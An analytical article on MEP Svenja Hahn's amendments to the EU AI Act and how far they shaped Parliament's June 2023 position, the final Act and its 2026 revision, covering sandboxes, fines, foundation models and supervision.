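Hahn and her colleagues wrote their amendments for a deadline five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their definition of general-purpose AI, amendment 926, gave examples such as speech recognition, video generation and translation, and described these systems as "largely customizable and often open source". ChatGPT was not open source, and millions of people used it without adapting it. Article 3a worked best when there was a company between the developer and the public, because without one nobody would have had the full duties of a provider.

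By spring 2023, the European Parliament's negotiators had created separate rules for foundation models, the large models that underlie systems like ChatGPT. Parliament's position required developers of these models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers also had to check their data sources, test their models, limit energy use, write documentation for companies that build on the models, and register the models in an EU database. Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

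Renew later claimed credit for these rules, but most of them had no counterpart in Article 3a. The two texts overlap on cybersecurity and information for other companies. Parliament also dropped the idea that a developer's main duties depend on how others use its system, since the new rules applied to a model before anyone had chosen a use for it.

In November 2023 the German government, to which Hahn's party belonged, joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing codes of conduct instead. The final Act kept binding duties but placed the heaviest on fewer developers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers must also write technical documentation and give information about their models to companies that build on them, though some open-source models are exempt from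 these two duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The final law includes a similar version of one part of Article 3a. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, for example by making it rank job applicants, becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The Act also adds duties for the model's developer, but these don't relieve the company of its own.

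### The 2026 revision

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay and simplify the high-risk rules. Its stated reasons were that member states were late in designating authorities and assessment bodies, and that harmonised standards were missing. These standards describe in technical detail how a company can meet the requirements.

The rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, according to the European Parliament's committee report. McNamara, who represented LIBE, belongs to Renew, as Tudorache did. Hahn was again the group's shadow rapporteur in IMCO. On 11 March 2026 the rapporteurs prepared proposals for a meeting with the shadow rapporteurs, and Table.Briefings (2026) published them. The rapporteurs wanted to keep a clause that exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless these change significantly, and to shorten a grace period for watermarking, the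 marking of AI-generated content, to three months. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 26 March.

The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, postpones the obligations for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply. The Commission had proposed delaying the Annex III rules until December 2027 at the latest, and the rules for AI in regulated products until August 2028.

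Hahn had signed amendments about late standards four years earlier. Amendment 2125 would have given the Commission six months to request all the necessary standards, and amendment 3008 would have lengthened a transitional period if the request came late. Amendment 3001 apparently would have doubled the time before the Act applied, from 24 to 48 months, although Parltrack runs the numbers together as "248", which leaves some doubt. A 48-month period starting at the Act's entry into force would have ended in August 2028.

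Other parts of the revision resemble her 2022 amendments, though this doesn't show that she brought them about. Amendments 1423 and 1429 covered AI in regulated products only if it was the "main" safety component. The new law excludes AI that serves only purposes such as convenience, user assistance or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Amendment 2942 required the Commission to look for overlaps with other EU laws. The new law requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product safety rules already give equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited.

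The revision keeps the wording of the exemption for Annex III systems and does not restore the risk test Hahn had supported, so the hiring tool remains high-risk, though its provider has more time to comply. The new law also requires more of original providers than amendment 1977 did. When another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out that use.

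## What part did she play in the position adopted in June 2023?

Hahn was one of about a dozen negotiators who turned some 3,000 amendments into Parliament's position. Press reports on the talks mostly describe what the groups wanted, not what individual shadow rapporteurs did, so her part is easier to see in the text of the position. It closely follows amendments she signed on sandboxes and incident reports, and fairly closely follows those on research, but it also includes rules that other groups wanted and she had not asked for.

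### The compromise talks

From autumn 2022 the rapporteurs circulated draft compromises in batches and discussed them with the shadow rapporteurs. The European People's Party (EPP), the Greens and the European Conservatives and Reformists each had two shadow rapporteurs, according to *Artificial intelligence act* (2024). Renew had one, Hahn, in addition to its rapporteur, Tudorache.

One of these drafts, dated 21 October 2022 and published by Table.Media, covers confidentiality, fines and the final provisions. It marks passages with the numbers of the amendments that influenced them. Hahn had signed 24 amendments to these chapters. The draft lists 15 of them as covered by the compromise and six as falling; the other three are on neither list.

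The draft could list an amendment as "covered" without adopting what it proposed. Amendment 2830 would have cut the maximum fine for banned practices from €30 million or 6% of turnover to €20 million or 4%. The draft lists it as covered but raises the fine to €40 million or 7%. The draft repeats amendment 2803 almost word for word, which limited the data authorities could request from companies to what they needed to assess a risk, and also credits similar amendments from the EPP and the Conservatives. It took over amendment 2942, on overlaps with other laws, and amendment 2926, which set a minimum transition period of 24 months for new obligations that the Commission might add later. It rejected the longer wait before the Act would apply.

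The more contested subjects took until spring. On 26 January 2023, negotiators discussed sandboxes and new criteria for high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial Intelligence, European Parliament continues its work on high-risk AI systems*. The rapporteurs then proposed a longer list of high-risk uses. Its biometrics section would have covered even Lensa, an app that generates avatars, according to Biometric Update's *New compromise amendments for EU AI Act high-risk areas*. On 15 February, the shadow rapporteurs met for five hours without agreeing on any compromise, although participants said their positions had moved closer, according to Table.Media's *Negotiations on AI Act continue* (2023).

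MEPs reached a deal on 27 April. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes one of the trades involved. Two weeks earlier, negotiators had considered banning AI for the general monitoring of private communications, much as Hahn had proposed in amendment 1286. The EPP objected, and the others dropped the ban in exchange for the EPP accepting limits on facial recognition in recorded footage. The article does not name Hahn, so it is unclear whether she had revived the ban or agreed to give it up.

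The negotiators also argued over whether the ban on manipulation should cover only "purposeful" techniques. They kept the word because they did not want to ban too much, even though intent is difficult to prove. According to Parltrack, this matches amendment 428, which Tudorache signed. Parliament's position combines this with Hahn's wording. It requires the techniques to be purposefully manipulative but accepts either the aim or the effect of distorting someone's behaviour.

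Other groups also won changes. At the Greens' request, AI that manages energy grids or water supplies would count as high-risk if it posed a severe environmental risk. The centre-left got the recommender systems of very large online platforms added to the high-risk list. High-risk systems would also have to keep records of their environmental footprint. The risk test for Annex III systems was closer to what Hahn had wanted.

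### The votes of May and June 2023

Under the deal, all groups had to support the compromise and could not table alternatives, though the EPP got a partial exception for biometrics. The day before the committee vote, Table.Media called the compromise "rickety", although the shadow rapporteurs had promised to support all of it. Benifei expected a large majority for the text and a separate vote on the biometric ban, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support*.

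Bird & Bird's *AI Act moves to plenary vote in European Parliament* reports that the committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7. Another count in the trade press, 57 to 36 with 10 abstentions, may come from a separate ballot.

Hahn's speech in the debate on 13 June is her only plenary speech on the Act listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The groups had settled nearly all of the text in April, so a speech could hardly change it by then. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

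### "A clear liberal handwriting"

After the committee vote, Hahn said in a Renew Europe release that the text bore "a clear liberal handwriting" and defied both "conservative surveillance wishes" and "left-wing fantasies of over-regulation". Tudorache said in the same release that all major political groups supported the position, and that it helped start-ups and industry while protecting fundamental rights and strengthening democratic oversight. Benifei told Agence Europe that the negotiators could be proud of their work, and that a strong majority would help them in the talks with the member states.

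The rapporteurs' description fits the vote better. Renew held only about a seventh of the seats, and a text that won 499 votes had to include provisions that several groups wanted. The left, for example, got more regulation of platforms' recommender systems. Hahn's claim is easier to check against a priority she named herself, to "significantly strengthen experimentation on AI in regulatory sandboxes".

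### How a sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), traces the idea to British rules for financial technology in 2016. It cites studies suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in that industry.

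Suppose the company with the hiring tool does not know how thoroughly it must test for bias. It applies to the national authority, and the two agree on what to test and for how long. While the company tries out the tool, the authority looks for risks and explains what the law requires. Under the final Act, the authority writes a report at the end, which the company can use to show that the tool complies. The company remains liable if its tests harm anyone.

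The Commission had already proposed sandboxes in 2021, but member states could choose whether to set them up, and the Commission would decide later how they worked. Hahn signed several amendments to change this, according to Parltrack:

- Amendment 2294 allowed the Commission and "other competent entities" to run sandboxes, not only national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor.
- Amendment 2334 required detailed rules within 12 months. Procedures had to be simple, start-ups had to be able to use the sandbox to complete their conformity assessment at much lower cost, and every member state had to recognise participation in another's sandbox.
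- Amendment 2340 created an EU-wide sandboxing programme, and amendment 3312 described it in a new annex. The programme would have had a single portal, separate sandboxes for physical products and software, and a laboratory where authorities could develop tools for enforcing the Act.

The position that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 required every member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or with others, and let the Commission set up sandboxes at EU level. Its rules on procedures and recognition closely follow amendment 2334, including the wording that participation "carries the same legal effects across the Union", which is also in the final Act.

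Parliament did not adopt the programme as such, but it kept parts of the annex. Parliament's text required the Commission to create a single online interface where companies could seek "non-binding guidance" on whether their products complied. The annex had asked for such guidance in almost the same words, and that wording also reached the final Act.

Amendment 2881 would have protected sandbox participants from fines if they followed the authority's recommendations. The idea appeared to have failed when the October 2022 draft on fines dropped it, but the article on sandboxes that Parliament adopted contains a similar protection for companies that follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The final Act kept this protection.

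So Hahn's claim to have strengthened sandboxes is largely justified, though she was not alone. The most important change, the duty on member states, is missing from amendment 2294. Amendment 2334 refers to a member state's "obligation in paragraph 1", which suggests that it was written for a different version of that paragraph. The industry committee also pushed for sandboxes in its opinion, whose rapporteur was Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the EPP (European Parliament, 2023). Some of the shared wording may come from that opinion.

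The topic was also less contentious than biometrics. According to the Council of the EU, the negotiators settled most of the chapter on innovation on 18 July 2023, at only the second political trilogue. Conservatives and governments could easily accept this liberal priority, so its adoption is weaker evidence of a liberal victory than if they had resisted it.

Putting the sandboxes into practice has been harder. After the 2026 revision, member states have until 2 August 2027 to get theirs running, according to Future of Life Institute's *Chapter VI*. Marcelin reports that researchers see problems with the sandboxes' design and timing and a risk of fragmentation. Mutual recognition solves only part of this, because if every sandbox has the same legal effect, a company has a reason to choose the most lenient one.

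### Small firms and research

The Commission had proposed priority access to sandboxes and lower conformity assessment fees for "small-scale providers", meaning firms with fewer than 50 employees. Amendments 2375 and 2387 extended both benefits to start-ups and all small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which can have up to 249 employees. Parliament adopted both extensions but limited priority access to firms established in the EU. The annex Hahn had signed would have opened the sandboxes to foreign firms as well. Parliament also wanted fees to reflect a firm's stage of development and the demand in its market.

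The lower fees help only companies that pay an outside assessor. The maker of the hiring tool does not, so it gains nothing from them. A small manufacturer of medical devices could benefit more.

Another proposal for small firms failed. The Commission wanted to exempt credit-scoring systems from the high-risk rules if small-scale providers built them for their own use. Amendment 3136 would have extended this to all SMEs and start-ups. Parliament instead replaced the exemption with one for systems that detect financial fraud. Dropping the small-provider exemption seems right, since being refused credit harms a borrower just as much when the lender is small.

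Hahn also signed two amendments exempting research. Amendment 861 excluded AI systems, "including their output", that serve only scientific research and development, such as a university's system for analysing telescope images. Amendment 863 excluded research and development on any AI system as long as it did not lead to a product on the market. This covered a company's early experiments with its hiring tool, for example. According to the European Parliament's draft voting list, eight Renew members signed both amendments, but Tudorache did not.

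Parliament's position exempted research, testing and development from the Act before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The company could experiment with made-up applications without following the Act's rules, but not with real applicants. Amendment 863 had no such limit. In a recital, Parliament also called for excluding systems built solely for scientific research, in language very close to amendment 399, which Hahn had signed.

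The final Act contains both exemptions, and the one for scientific systems is nearly identical to amendment 861. But the member states had used almost the same wording in their December 2022 position, so the match does not show that the idea came from Hahn's group.

### Stricter supervision

Some amendments she signed were stricter than the Commission's proposal, which sits oddly with her complaints about bureaucracy. Others reduced the fines:

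| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Amendment she signed | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central body | Advisory board of national authorities, chaired by the Commission | 2400: board with legal personality | Independent AI Office with legal personality | AI Office within the Commission, and a board of member states |
| Registering use by public authorities | No duty | 2252: before they use a high-risk system | Same duty, also for the largest digital platforms | Duty kept, but police and border authorities use a non-public section |
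| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days | 2657: within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, sooner in the gravest cases |
| Maximum fine for banned practices | €30 million or 6% of turnover | 2830: €20 million or 4% | €40 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Maximum fine for most other breaches | €20 million or 4% | 2848: €10 million or 2%, only for gross negligence | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |

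Legal personality would have let the board hire its own staff and sign contracts. The rapporteurs went further and proposed replacing the board with a much more centralised AI Office, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*. The October 2022 draft still had "AI Board/Office" in brackets, so the groups had apparently not decided yet. Parliament adopted the legal status that amendment 2400 had asked for, under another name, but the final Act dropped it.

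The duty to register matters because providers register a product, not each place that uses it. If a welfare office buys a system for checking claims, claimants cannot learn from the provider's entry that their own office uses it. Amendment 2252 closed this gap for public authorities. It did not cover private employers, so an applicant rejected by the hiring tool would still have had no entry to look up.

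The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches the GDPR's for data breaches. It means authorities find out sooner, but a company may not know after three days whether its AI caused the harm. Amendment 2664 reduced the burden by sparing companies a second report if another law already required one.

### Her verdict on the final Act

When negotiators reached the trilogue deal in December 2023, Hahn said in a release from Renew Europe (2023) that the Act set "innovation-friendly rules". She was less enthusiastic when Parliament approved it in March 2024. "I had strived for an even more innovation-friendly regulation," she said in Renew Europe's release, but she considered it important that developers now had a legal framework. She saw successes in the risk classification, the sandboxes and a definition of AI in line with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

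Hahn was partly successful on the definition of AI. She had signed amendment 912, which borrowed phrases from the OECD's definition, and amendment 358, which called for keeping the Act's definition aligned with it. But she had also signed amendments 3017 and 3024, which would have removed logic-based and statistical methods from the Commission's list of AI techniques, leaving mainly machine learning. Parliament instead dropped the whole list, and the final Act covers logic-based systems that can draw inferences.

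She did not mention biometric surveillance in her March statement, although two months earlier she had called the text an attack on civil rights. She also did not say in the statement how she had voted.
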